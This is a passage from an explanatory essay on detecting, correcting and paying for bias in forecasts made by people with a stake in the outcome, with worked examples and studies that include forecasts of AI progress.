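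An evaluator can estimate α from a forecaster's track record. If 15 of the engineer's last 20 jobs finished sooner than she forecast, the estimate is 15/20, or 0.75, and she has behaved as if overruns were three times as bad as early finishes. Twenty jobs are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for α runs from about 0.56 to 0.94, which corresponds to a ratio of 1.3 to 16.

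Elliott and colleagues applied the method to the International Monetary Fund's budget forecasts for 1976 to 1995. For Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States, the fund's current-year forecasts overstated the deficit in 15 or 17 of the 20 years. The fund behaved as if understating a deficit were three to six times as bad as overstating one. Frankel later found the opposite bias in governments' own budget forecasts.

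A suitable α could excuse any bias if the evaluator looked only at the average, but the same α has to fit every situation the forecaster could recognise in advance. If three quarters of an engineer's jobs finish early both after a late job and after an early one, a single α explains her record. If 95% finish early after a late job and 55% after an early one, no single α does, and she is overreacting to the last result. In the budget data, the tests rejected rational forecasting 36 times when errors in either direction counted equally and seven times when α could vary. *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality with Many Moments* (Lee and Wang, 2023) extends the approach with a procedure for choosing which of many such conditions to use.

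The professional forecasters also look better under this method. When the tests assumed that overestimates and underestimates were equally bad for the forecaster, they rejected rationality for between 19 and 56 of the 108, depending on what information they included. When the tests allowed one kind of error to be worse than the other, the number of rejections fell close to what chance would produce. Most estimates of α lay between 0.3 and 0.5. An α of 0.4 means that an overestimate is one and a half times as bad as an underestimate, which is plausible. But Elliott and colleagues warn that the test has little power with so few forecasts from each person, so passing it is weak evidence that someone uses information well. The ordinary test, which treats both kinds of error as equally bad, can also miss poor use of information when a forecaster's unequal losses offset its effect.

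An estimate of α doesn't show whose preferences it reflects. The engineer who forecasts 17.5 weeks may fear blame for a delay, or her manager may have asked for a date safe to promise customers. In the second case she has no bias to correct. The manager can prevent the confusion by asking for a specific quantity, such as the date the job has an even chance of meeting.

Comparing forecasters by employer is a rough way to check whether the asymmetry comes from interest. The Livingston survey of American economists records where each forecaster works, and Elliott and colleagues used it to compare six academics, 12 industry economists and 15 bank economists. Estimates of α tended to be closer to one half for the academics. Elliott and colleagues also tested whether each economist forecast rationally while treating overprediction and underprediction as equally bad. At the 10% level, the test rejected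 this for none of the academics, one of the industry economists and six of the bank economists. We would expect this pattern if interest caused the asymmetry, but six academics are too few to rely on.

For probability forecasts, the outcome weights have the same role as α and are similarly ambiguous, since forecasts that are too low could reflect either hedging or sincere pessimism.

### Comparing the score with the one she expected

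A forecaster's probabilities imply the score she expects. Under the quadratic reward, someone who reports a probability r and believes it expects to score 1 − r(1 − r). *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, an essay in the Metaculus Journal, proposes comparing this expected score with her actual score. The comparison accounts for the difficulty of the questions, because a forecaster who answers only easy ones will both expect and get a high score.

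If events forecast at r happen with frequency p, the average score falls short of the implied one by

(r − p)(2r − 1)

For 200 forecasts of 0.65 and a frequency of 0.55, the implied score is 0.7725 and the actual score is 0.7425. The shortfall of 0.03 is the gap between forecast and frequency (0.10) multiplied by 2r − 1 (0.30), where r is the forecast. When every forecast is the same, this test is equivalent to the first one on another scale. When forecasts vary, the factor 2r − 1 gives more weight to confident ones. It also changes sign at 0.5, so overconfidence in high forecasts and in low ones adds up instead of cancelling.

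The table shows the result of each test when half of the events have a 0.3 chance and half have a 0.7 chance. The results are for a record long enough for luck to average out.

| What the forecaster does | Reports | Average gap | Intercept and slope | Implied score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | 0.3, 0.7 | 0 | 0 and 1 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Adds 0.1 to everything | 0.4, 0.8 | 0.10 | −0.10 and 1 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
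| Exaggerates | 0.2, 0.8 | 0 | 0.17 and 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Shades towards 0.5 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0 | −0.50 and 2 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Always says 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | No line to fit | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Adds 0.1 to events she wants, subtracts 0.1 from the rest | 0.4, 0.8 and 0.2, 0.6 | 0 | 0.10 and 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

The manager is looking for the forecaster in the last row. Without sorting the questions by which outcome this forecaster wanted, the manager would mistake her for someone mildly overconfident.

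Someone who always says 0.5 passes the comparison of scores, as the Metaculus Journal essay points out, so nobody should pay forecasters for a small difference between the two scores. The comparison can also miss uniform optimism. If the true chances had been 0.1 and 0.7, the forecaster who adds 0.1 to everything would have both expected and received 0.84, because her underconfidence on unlikely events would have offset her overconfidence on likely ones.

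### Comparing people and changing stakes

A manager learns more when an interested forecaster and a neutral one answer identical questions on the same day, because both then face the same luck and difficulty. Suppose an interested engineer's forecasts average 0.10 higher than a neutral colleague's, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.15 across questions. After 20 questions, the average difference is about three standard errors from zero. The manager can calculate this before any outcomes are known.

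Finding out which of them is right takes far longer. If the engineer always says 0.7, her colleague always says 0.6 and 60% of products ship, the colleague scores better by an average of only 0.01 per question. The manager would need about 750 questions for an 80% chance of showing that the colleague scores better. Until then, the engineer can reasonably claim that her higher numbers come from knowing the product.

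The manager can also compare one person's forecasts before and after her stake changes, for example when she moves to a different team or sells her shares. Her skill and temperament stay much the same, so they are unlikely to explain a change in her forecasts. News that arrives in the meantime could explain it, so the manager still needs to compare her with a colleague whose stake didn't change. If the engineer's forecasts were 0.10 higher than the colleague's before she moved and 0.02 higher afterwards, the gap shrank by 0.08 when she lost the stake.

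That drop could have other causes. The engineer may no longer see the test results, or she may have left because she had stopped believing in the product. A change she didn't choose, such as a new company-wide bonus scheme, is better evidence than a transfer she requested.

### False alarms

Managers tend to review forecasts when something has gone wrong. Suppose an honest engineer gives each of 100 products a 0.8 chance of shipping on time, and 80 of them do. If her manager reviews only the 20 late products, she will look far too optimistic, because she gave each of them a 0.8 chance.

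Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2017), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, showed that judging forecasts only on extreme outcomes can make an exaggerated forecast look better than a good one. They simulated 10,000 outcomes with a standard deviation of 1 and compared a forecast that used all the available information with one that deliberately added 2.5 to that forecast. Over all the outcomes, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the good forecast and 6.96 for the exaggerated one. Among the highest 5% of outcomes, the errors were 2.12 and 1.61.

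Sorting the whole record by outcome has the same defect, even if the evaluator leaves nothing out. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) gives the example of a supermarket that forecasts each item's average daily sales. Every item that sold nothing on a given day had a forecast above zero, so all of those forecasts look too high, however good they were. The remedy is to group cases by forecast and then check the outcomes, so the engineer's manager should look at all 100 products rated at 0.8.

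Related questions also create false alarms. Suppose the 200 forecasts in the first example cover 20 projects, with ten questions about each, and errors within a project have a correlation of 0.2. The variance of the average is then 1 + 9 × 0.2, or 2.8, times as large as it would be if the errors were independent. The record carries as much information as about 71 independent forecasts, and the gap falls from 2.8 standard errors to 1.7.

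A forecaster who chooses which questions to answer can look biased even when her forecasts are honest. Suppose every product has a 0.6 chance of shipping, and an engineer's honest but noisy estimate is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.7. Her estimates are right on average across all products. But if she volunteers forecasts only for the products she rates at 0.7, about 60% of those will ship, just as if she had inflated her forecasts. The manager can avoid this by choosing the questions and asking for an answer to each. Letting the engineer choose can also hide a bias, if she declines the questions on which she would be tempted to misreport.

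An evaluator who tests many forecasters will see bias in some honest ones by chance. If forty forecasters are all honest, independent tests at the 5% level will flag two of them on average. A warning that leads people to prevent the problem will also look like a mistake.

### Forecasts of AI progress

Interest is hard to detect in forecasts about artificial intelligence because the people with the most to gain from rapid progress often know the most about the technology. An engineer at an AI company may own shares in it, need customers to believe in its products and have used a model that the public hasn't seen. If she expects faster progress than a professor does, the reason could be her interest or her information.

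It is also unclear who counts as neutral. A researcher known for warning about AI loses credibility if progress stalls, as does a well-known sceptic if it continues. Even superforecasters, people with proven records of accurate forecasting, can have a stake, as when the Forecasting Research Institute asked them when AI would outperform them at forecasting. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) disputes the institute's summary of their answers, but Good Judgment has its own interest because it promotes superforecasters' work.

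The longest record comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 169 superforecasters and specialists. By mid-2025, 38 of its questions had answers. The table shows the forecasts and results that the institute highlights for AI and climate technology in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* MATH, MMLU and QuALITY are standard tests of AI systems in mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

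| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability given to the score AI reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | Happened |
| The same for MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | Happened |
| The same for QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | Happened |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | Happened in July 2025 |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
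| Carbon dioxide captured directly from air, 2024 | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters, who were less involved in the field, underestimated it more. An evaluator who had lowered the experts' AI forecasts to correct for enthusiasm would have made them less accurate. But the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in all six rows, and on climate technology this made them less accurate, so the tendency that looks like knowledge in AI looks like wishful thinking there. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

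The four AI results are also less independent than they look, because they all depended on the same few years of improvement in language models. They would favour the experts' probabilities over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1 if they were separate events, but by nearer to 3 to 1 if they amount to a single event. Choosing them because they were surprising also brings back the forecaster's dilemma, since anyone who predicted very fast progress on everything would look wise on these questions.

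In mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey whose experts include technical staff at leading AI companies. The survey allows a rough comparison of forecasters by their stake in the outcome. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences between the beliefs of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals. If working in industry strongly inflated forecasts, a difference should have appeared. But a job title is a poor measure of a stake, because an academic may own shares in an AI company and an industry professional may work for a firm that AI threatens.

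*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. Those leaders have unusual access to information and an unusual amount to gain from being believed. Either could explain the gap. Neither the paired comparison nor the tests of a track record can separate the two explanations, because the leaders' public statements are rarely scored answers to the panel's questions.

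Early results suggest that the panel has been too cautious, at least about benchmarks. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A comment on the post adds that the model solved five of 15 problems, so the percentage is imprecise, but it was still well above the forecast for 2026.

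The pattern recurred in spring 2026, when the panel forecast a measure by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates the length of the software tasks that an AI can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May. The survey closed three days later, so some people may have seen that result before they answered.

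Here the less involved groups did not consistently predict slower progress. Superforecasters expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks at that reliability by 2028, experts by 2030, and the public by 2037. A rule that treats superforecasters as the cautious, neutral benchmark and experts as the enthusiasts would already be out of date for that question.

People with strong views about AI's future have also had mixed results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people who chose to answer a survey, mostly after seeing it on social media or in a newsletter. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would turn out extremely badly. If those views had inflated their forecasts, they should have overestimated progress. Their median forecast was too high on a software engineering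 benchmark (88% against an actual 80.9%), too low on a cybersecurity one (62% against 82%) and almost exact on two others. They expected three leading AI companies to reach $16 billion in annualised revenue, but the figure was $30.4 billion.

Respondents overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem. They forecast 2%, and the actual figure was about 0.6%. People worried about AI might well expect others to share the worry, but one question isn't enough to establish that. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

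Good short-term forecasts also provide little support for a forecaster's views about the distant future. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions and their beliefs about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. A track record is therefore least useful for testing the claims in which people have the largest stakes.

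There appears to be no published comparison that scores AI forecasters with different personal stakes on the same resolved questions. The panel could supply one if it recorded members' shareholdings, employers and public commitments. It already repeats some questions. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, experts raised their average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-level scale, and superforecasters raised theirs from 7.50 to 7.89. If some members had joined or left AI companies in that period, comparing their changes in rating with those of the other members would help show whether interest affects forecasts. The comparison is necessary because opinion has also shifted more widely. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five groups of experts and finds that all of them have brought their estimates forward.

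## Correcting and weighting interested forecasts

A biased forecaster who knows a lot can be more useful than a neutral one who knows little. Suppose half of a firm's products have a 0.2 chance of shipping on time and the other half have a 0.8 chance. An engineer knows which are which but adds 0.1 to every forecast, so she reports 0.3 and 0.9. Her expected squared error is 0.17, of which 0.16 comes from chance and 0.01 from the added 0.1. A neutral colleague who can't tell the products apart always reports 0.5 and has an expected squared error of 0.25. If the manager subtracts 0.1 from each of the engineer's forecasts, her error falls to 0.16. Even without that correction, her forecasts would be more accurate than her colleague's unless she added more than about 0.37 to each one, with reports capped at 1.

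Subtracting a constant removes only the part of a bias that stays the same. If the engineer adds 0.2 to her forecast half the time and nothing the other half, her misreports raise her expected squared error by 0.02. Subtracting the average of 0.1 removes only half of that increase.

### Inverting a known incentive

A manager who knows what the engineer gains from a high forecast can work backwards from the report to the belief. When the benefit rises in proportion to the forecast, the engineer adds γ/(2β) under the quadratic reward, where γ/β is the value of the benefit relative to a unit of score. The manager therefore subtracts the same amount:

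p = r − γ/(2β)

If γ/β is 0.2, she reads a report of 0.7 as 0.6.

Lovén and Tarkoma give a more general version, in which the benefit must change smoothly but need not rise in a straight line. The engineer's best report must also be strictly between 0 and 1. Under the quadratic reward, the manager subtracts γ/(2β) times the slope of the benefit at the reported value. Suppose the first testers help more than later ones, so the slope at a report of r is 2(1 − r). With the same ratio of 0.2, the manager subtracts 0.06 from a report of 0.7 and 0.02 from a report of 0.9.

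The manager can also undo a hedge. If the engineer has reported half the odds she believes, the manager doubles the reported odds, which turns a probability of 0.43 back into 0.6.

The manager will rarely know these values exactly, but a rough estimate is often good enough. If the engineer adds b, subtracting c brings the forecast closer to her belief whenever c is between 0 and 2b. Subtracting 0.15 when she has added 0.1, for example, still halves the error. Adjusting in the wrong direction always increases the error.

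### Recalibrating from past outcomes

Inversion recovers what the engineer believes, so if hope has raised her belief, the corrected forecast will still be too high. Recalibration instead replaces each report with how often the event happened after similar reports. If 55% of the products to which the engineer gave about a 0.7 chance of shipping on time did so, the manager treats her next 0.7 as 0.55. When there are too few forecasts at each level, the manager can fit a line to the whole record and use it to correct each forecast. If the line is 0.17 + 0.67 × forecast, a report of 0.8 becomes about 0.7 and a report of 0.2 becomes about 0.3.

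The manager doesn't have to know why the forecasts are biased, because the record shows the combined effect of hope, hedging and influence. But she should still sort the questions by which answer the engineer wanted. Suppose half of the events have a 0.3 chance and half have a 0.7 chance, and the engineer adds 0.1 when she wants the event and subtracts 0.1 when she doesn't. Fitting a single line to her whole record removes only a fifth of the squared error from her misreports, while fitting separate lines to the events she wanted and those she didn't removes all of it.

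Correcting a forecaster's bias from a short record can do more harm than good. If each event has about a 0.6 chance of happening, the average gap between forecasts and outcomes over n independent forecasts has a variance of about 0.24/n from luck alone. Subtracting the whole gap from later forecasts removes the squared bias but adds an expected squared error of about that size. For a bias of 0.1, the squared bias is 0.01, so the correction reduces the expected error only after about 24 forecasts. After 12, it adds about 0.02, twice what it removes.

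A manager with a dozen forecasts does better to subtract part of the gap. If engineers' biases are typically about 0.1 in either direction, the best share to subtract is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.24/n)

The correction is a third of the gap after 12 forecasts and about four fifths after 100. If the manager already knows that her engineers forecast too high by 0.05 on average, she should start with a correction of 0.05 and move it the same share of the way towards this engineer's own gap.

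Reliably detecting a bias of 0.1 takes many more forecasts than this, so a manager can reasonably correct an engineer's forecasts long before she has enough evidence to accuse the engineer of bias.

### Measuring how a person reports known odds

Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues (2009), in *A Truth Serum for Non-Bayesians*, propose a correction based on how each person responds to the scoring rule. They first ask the forecaster to report probabilities for events whose true probabilities are known, paying her by the quadratic reward. Her answers give a curve relating true probabilities to her reports, which they use to convert her later reports back into probabilities. If an engineer reports 0.74 for a dice roll with a true chance of 0.8, and later reports 0.74 for a launch, the manager reads the second report as 0.8.

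In one experiment, 93 people reported on known probabilities from 0.05 to 1. They answered exactly 0.5 in 15.3% of their reports, compared with the 5% that honest reporting would have produced. When several true probabilities lead to the same report of 0.5, analysts can't recover the true probability from the report. In 2011, Kothiyal, Spinu and Wakker proposed adding a constant to one of the two payments, which keeps the scoring rule proper and stops reports from clustering at 0.5.

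The curve covers habits that a person brings to dice and launches alike, such as risk aversion at a given level of payment. It doesn't cover an interest in the launch itself:

- The engineer has no bonus or job riding on the dice, so the curve contains no hedge against a delay.
- Nobody assigns testers according to what she says about the dice, so she has no influence motive.
- She has no reason to hope for a particular number, and can calculate the odds even if she does.
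- She can't make the dice come up as she predicted.

The manager could measure hedging by paying a bonus on some of the dice, but the bonus would need to match what the launch is worth to the engineer, whose career may depend on it. The engineer may also be more cautious about a launch with unknown odds than about dice with known ones, and the correction does not remove that caution. Offerman and colleagues consider this useful to researchers who want to measure people's attitudes to unknown odds, but it is unhelpful to a manager who wants only the probability.

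### When a correction stops working

When forecasts bunch at an approval threshold, a correction can be right only on average. In the earlier example, everyone whose belief was between 0.45 and 0.65 reported 0.65. If beliefs across that range are equally common, the manager should treat a report of 0.65 as about 0.55.

A correction can also become wrong when the forecaster's incentive changes. Suppose the firm stops assigning testers by forecast, and the engineer starts reporting the 0.6 she believes. A manager who keeps subtracting 0.1 will now get 0.5, which is as far from the engineer's belief as the uncorrected forecast used to be. The manager should review the correction whenever the engineer's pay, job or audience changes, even if the recent record looks good.

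If the engineer learns of the correction, her response depends on which number the manager scores. Suppose the manager subtracts c, assigns testers by the corrected forecast, and still scores the original report. The engineer loses the same number of testers whatever she reports, so raising her report by 0.01 gains her as much as before. She therefore still adds γ/(2β), and the correction works even though she knows about it.

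If the manager scores the corrected forecast, the engineer cares only about r − c, for both the score and the testers. She chooses

r − c = p + γ/(2β)

so she adds c to her report and cancels the correction completely. With γ/(2β) and c both equal to 0.1, she reports 0.8 when she believes 0.6, and the manager corrects this to 0.7. If the manager notices that the reports are now 0.2 too high and subtracts 0.2, the engineer adds 0.3. The manager should therefore score what the engineer actually said.

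### Whether audiences discount interested advice

Stock analysts' customers have to make this correction themselves. In *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?*, Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2004) tested whether they do, using trades on the New York Stock Exchange from 1993 to 2002. They used small trades, mainly those up to $20,000, as a proxy for individual investors and large trades as a proxy for institutions. For each recommendation, they compared the balance between buyer-initiated and seller-initiated trades on that trading day and the next with the normal balance.

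The table shows the reactions to analysts whose banks had not helped the company to issue shares.

| Recommendation | Large investors | Small investors |
|---|---|---|
| Strong buy | Bought | Bought, about twice as strongly |
| Buy | No clear reaction | Bought |
| Hold | Sold | No clear reaction |
| Sell or strong sell | Sold | Sold |

Only 4.5% of stock analysts' recommendations were negative, so "hold" was usually bad news. Large investors behaved as if they had moved every recommendation down a step, whereas small investors took them literally. Large investors, but not small ones, also discounted "buy" and "strong buy" further when the analyst's bank had a relationship with the company.

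Individual investors might struggle to find out which analysts have an underwriting relationship with the company they cover. But this doesn't explain why small investors failed to discount recommendations in general, since anyone who followed the recommendations could see that analysts almost never said "sell". Small investors also gave no special weight to analysts at firms that never underwrite shares, who are easy to identify and had the least upward bias. Large investors may have reacted less to good recommendations partly because they already knew the news, although that wouldn't explain why they sold after a "hold".

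Taking analysts' recommendations literally hurt small investors' returns. The more small investors bought after a recommendation, the worse the stock tended to perform over the next three, six and twelve months. Malmendier and Shanthikumar calculate that, per dollar traded, large trades earned 4% to 5% a year more than small ones. The blog Overcoming Bias turned the finding into a joking guide for small investors, which lowers unaffiliated analysts' recommendations by one step and affiliated analysts' by two.

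Large investors paid attention to changes in stock recommendations as well as their levels. They bought after an upgrade to "buy" and sold after a downgrade to "buy". Tracking changes works well when a bias is steady but its size is unknown. If an engineer always adds the same amount, a fall in her forecast from 0.8 to 0.7 means her belief has fallen by 0.1, even if the manager doesn't know how much she adds.

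### Raising the bar

Although no correction can undo bunching, the manager may still make the right decisions. Suppose she must decide whether to announce a launch date to customers. An announcement earns the firm $350,000 if the product ships on time and costs it $650,000 if the product is late, so announcing breaks even when the probability of shipping on time is 0.65. The engineer wants the announcement and values it at 0.04 of a unit of score, or $4 when the maximum reward is $100.

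If the manager announces whenever the forecast is at least 0.65, every engineer whose belief is 0.45 or higher will get an announcement. If beliefs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the firm gains an average of $41,250 per product, compared with $61,250 if the manager could see the beliefs.

Lovén and Tarkoma prove that a straight-line approval rule can't sort the products correctly. To reject everyone who believes less than 0.65, the rule must give every report below 0.65 zero chance of approval. Otherwise, someone who believed one of those numbers could report it honestly and sometimes be approved. But a straight line that is zero over a range is zero everywhere, so a straight-line rule that rejects every bad product must also reject every good one.

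The best rule therefore has a jump or a bend, which causes misreporting that the manager can't undo. Engineers would also inflate their forecasts under a straight-line rule, but with the quadratic reward she could correct nearly all of them by subtracting a constant.

She can, however, choose the bar so that only the right people find it worthwhile to reach. For this she uses the reserve report, which is the number above the break-even point at which lying costs the break-even engineer exactly what approval is worth. Under the quadratic reward, with a break-even point of 0.65 and approval worth 0.04, the reserve report r satisfies

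(r − 0.65)² = 0.04

so r is 0.85. An engineer who believes 0.64 would lose $4.41 in expected score by reporting 0.85, which is more than the $4 that approval is worth, so she reports honestly and the manager rejects her. One who believes 0.66 would lose only $3.61, so she reports 0.85 and gets her announcement.

| What she believes | Report with the bar at 0.65 | Decision | Report with the bar at 0.85 | Decision |
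|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | 0.44 | Reject | 0.44 | Reject |
| 0.60 | 0.65 | Approve | 0.60 | Reject |
| 0.64 | 0.65 | Approve | 0.64 | Reject |
| 0.66 | 0.66 | Approve | 0.85 | Approve |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | Approve | 0.85 | Approve |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | Approve | 0.90 | Approve |

With the higher bar, the manager makes the same decisions as if she could see every belief, and the firm gains the full $61,250. Lovén and Tarkoma show that a reserve report leads to those decisions under every strictly proper score, however common good and bad products are, but the height of the bar depends on the score. Under the logarithmic reward, an approval worth 0.04 of a unit would give a reserve report of about 0.77.

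Instead of using a sharp cut-off, the manager could reject forecasts below 0.75, approve those from 0.85 upwards, and approve the ones in between by lottery, with a chance that rises steadily from 0 to 1. Every engineer above the break-even point would still prefer to report at least 0.85. In this example, the chance of approval has to rise by at least 0.1 for each extra 0.01 in the forecast, and a gentler slope makes some decisions wrong. A slope slightly below this minimum does little harm, because for small shortfalls the loss is roughly proportional to the cube of the shortfall.

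#### The conditions

The manager must set the bar before she hears the forecasts, and she must know how much the engineer values approval relative to the score. If approval is worth 0.09 to him, a bar of 0.85 lets through any product he believes has at least a 0.55 chance of success. If approval is worth only 0.01, the same bar shuts out good products whose chance of success is between 0.65 and 0.75. Engineers who value approval differently would need different bars.

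Approval also can't be worth too much. Under the quadratic reward, an engineer at the break-even point of 0.65 who reports 1 loses (1 − 0.65)², or 0.1225, of the maximum reward, which is the most they can lose by overstating their forecast. If the maximum reward is $100 and approval is worth more than $12.25, some engineers below the break-even point will report 1, and no bar will sort them correctly. This is the most serious practical limitation, because most approvals at work are worth far more than $12.25. For an approval worth $1,000, the manager would need a maximum reward of at least $8,163.

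A manager who can't pay that much could approve reports of 1 only some of the time. If approval is worth 0.49, a one-in-four chance of it is worth 0.1225, just low enough to discourage engineers below the break-even point from reporting 1. But she would then reject three quarters of the good products. Under the logarithmic reward, whose penalties have no limit, a reserve report always exists. When approval is valuable, though, that report may be so close to 1 that the forecaster faces an enormous penalty if the event doesn't happen.

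The theorem also assumes a single forecast of a yes-or-no event, made by someone with linear utility who chooses exactly the report that is best for her and cannot change the outcome. She must receive a score whatever the manager decides. This condition holds when the manager is deciding on an announcement, because the product ships on time or late either way. It fails if the manager might cancel the project, because a forecast about a cancelled project can't be scored.

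#### What the manager loses

With the bar at 0.85, everyone who believes the chance is between 0.65 and 0.85 reports 0.85. This doesn't matter if the manager uses the forecast only to decide on the announcement, but it matters a great deal if the support team also uses it to plan staffing or an insurer uses it to set a premium. If beliefs in that range are equally common, those users should treat a report of 0.85 as 0.75, but they can't tell whether the engineer believes the chance is 0.66 or 0.84. A payment that cancelled the engineer's interest would make the report honest without improving the manager's decisions.

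The manager can also check the model against the reports themselves. If the model is right, many forecasts will be exactly 0.85 and almost none will fall between 0.65 and 0.85. Frequent reports of 0.7 or 0.75 would suggest that the manager has misjudged the engineers' incentives or that some engineers are honest.

### Pooling forecasts from people with different interests

Managers combining several forecasts should first correct any bias they can estimate, then give less weight to forecasts whose remaining bias is uncertain. If the remaining errors are independent and average zero, the best weights are inversely proportional to the expected squared errors. Suppose a neutral outsider typically misses the best available estimate by 0.2, for a squared error of 0.04. An engineer typically misses by 0.05 through ordinary noise, and her bias after correction is uncertain by 0.1, so her expected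 squared error is 0.0025 + 0.01 = 0.0125. The engineer's forecast should get 76% of the weight, even though she cares about the outcome.

Ten engineers with the same stake deserve little more weight than one, because averaging their forecasts leaves their shared bias in place. When their forecasts are combined with one outsider's, the engineers together should get about 80% of the weight, compared with the 91% a simple average would give them. It is better to average the forecasts of people with the same interest first and then combine the group averages.

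The weights also change what forecasters gain by misreporting. If the manager assigns testers according to the pooled forecast, an engineer with a tenth of the weight gets only a tenth as many extra testers for each point she adds. If she still receives the quadratic reward for her own report, she will inflate her forecast by 0.01 instead of 0.1. Giving her 76% of the weight because she is well informed would raise this to 0.076. The manager should therefore re-estimate the bias after changing the weights.

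A person's interest in the outcome is not enough reason to exclude their forecast. The manager should ask whether it improves the prediction when added to everyone else's. She can test this by adding the interested forecasts to a regression of past outcomes on the neutral ones. If their coefficient is clearly different from zero, they contain information worth keeping. She can drop them if the coefficient is close to zero over a long record. The manager should also exclude any forecast that would be the same whatever the evidence, such as the forecast of 1 that an engineer whose forecasts aren't scored gives to every project she wants funded. The engineer may still have useful test results, which the manager can pass to somebody else.

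Averaging forecasts from people with opposite interests doesn't always cancel their biases. Suppose the engineer and a critic of the project both believe 0.6. The engineer adds 0.1, but the critic has three times as much to gain relative to the score and subtracts 0.3, so their average is 0.5. Equal and opposite biases can also fail to cancel near the ends of the scale. If both believe 0.9 and want to shift their reports by 0.2, the engineer can go only as high as 1 while the critic reports 0.7, so their average is 0.85.

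Competition among forecasters may not reduce the distortion in their forecasts. Malmendier and Shanthikumar found that affiliated analysts' recommendations were more distorted for stocks that more analysts covered.

Without any scoring, the engineer reports 1 and the critic reports 0 for every project, so their average is always 0.5. Their biases cancel exactly, but the average reflects nothing they know about any particular project. The manager would learn more by giving both sides' evidence to someone with no stake in the project and asking that person for the forecast.

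## Paying forecasters so that their interests cancel out

Correcting a forecast for the engineer's incentive leaves that incentive in place. The manager can instead change how she pays for the forecast so that the engineer no longer gains by misreporting. Each such change deals with one kind of interest.

| Interest | Change to the payment | What the manager has to know |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer benefits from the decision | Deduct that benefit from her score | How much each decision is worth to her |
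| She is risk-averse but has no stake | Pay in lottery tickets | Nothing about her attitude to risk |
| She is risk-averse but has no stake | Adjust each payment for her utility | Her utility function |
| Money is worth more to her in one outcome | Pay more per unit of score in the other outcome | The ratio between her outcome weights |
| She has a stake that the manager can't see | No general remedy | |
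| Hope has raised her belief | None, because she already reports what she believes | |

### Deducting the benefit of the decision

For an interest in the decision, Boutilier proposes a compensation rule:

payment = proper score − the forecaster's benefit from the decision taken

The forecaster still receives the benefit itself, so the deduction cancels it and only the proper score depends on her report.

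In the earlier example, the manager continues the project if the forecast is at least 0.65, and continuation is worth 0.04 units of score to the engineer, or $4 when the maximum reward is $100. Suppose the manager now deducts $4 whenever the project continues. The table shows what an engineer who believes the probability is 0.6 can expect. The totals include the $4 that continuation is worth to her.

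| Report | Decision | Expected reward | Total without the deduction | Total with the deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | Cancel | $76.00 | $76.00 | $76.00 |
| 0.65 | Continue | $75.75 | $79.75 | $75.75 |
| 0.70 | Continue | $75.00 | $79.00 | $75.00 |

The engineer reports 0.65 without the deduction and 0.6 with it. The deduction works the same way for a benefit of any size. If continuation were worth $1,000 to her, the manager would deduct $1,000, and reporting 0.65 would again leave her 25 cents worse off than reporting honestly.

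The benefit may also depend on the outcome. If continuing is worth $6 to the engineer when the product ships on time and $1 when it is late, the manager waits for the outcome and deducts whichever amount applies.

Boutilier proves that honesty is at least as good for such a forecaster as any alternative if and only if her payment equals a proper score minus her benefit from the decision taken. Honesty is better than every alternative if and only if that score is strictly proper. The manager can still choose the score and add a constant to it, and so could pay a $4 bonus for cancelling instead of deducting $4 for continuing.

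The manager doesn't have to reveal her bar. She can announce the score and promise to deduct whatever the engineer gains from her decision, as long as the engineer can check the decision later. Keeping the bar secret without making the deduction is a weaker protection, because an engineer who thinks the bar is probably near 0.65 still has a reason to report a slightly higher number than she believes.

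#### Projects that the manager cancels

A cancelled project leaves no outcome to score, a problem that Boutilier avoids by assuming that the manager observes the outcome whatever she decides.

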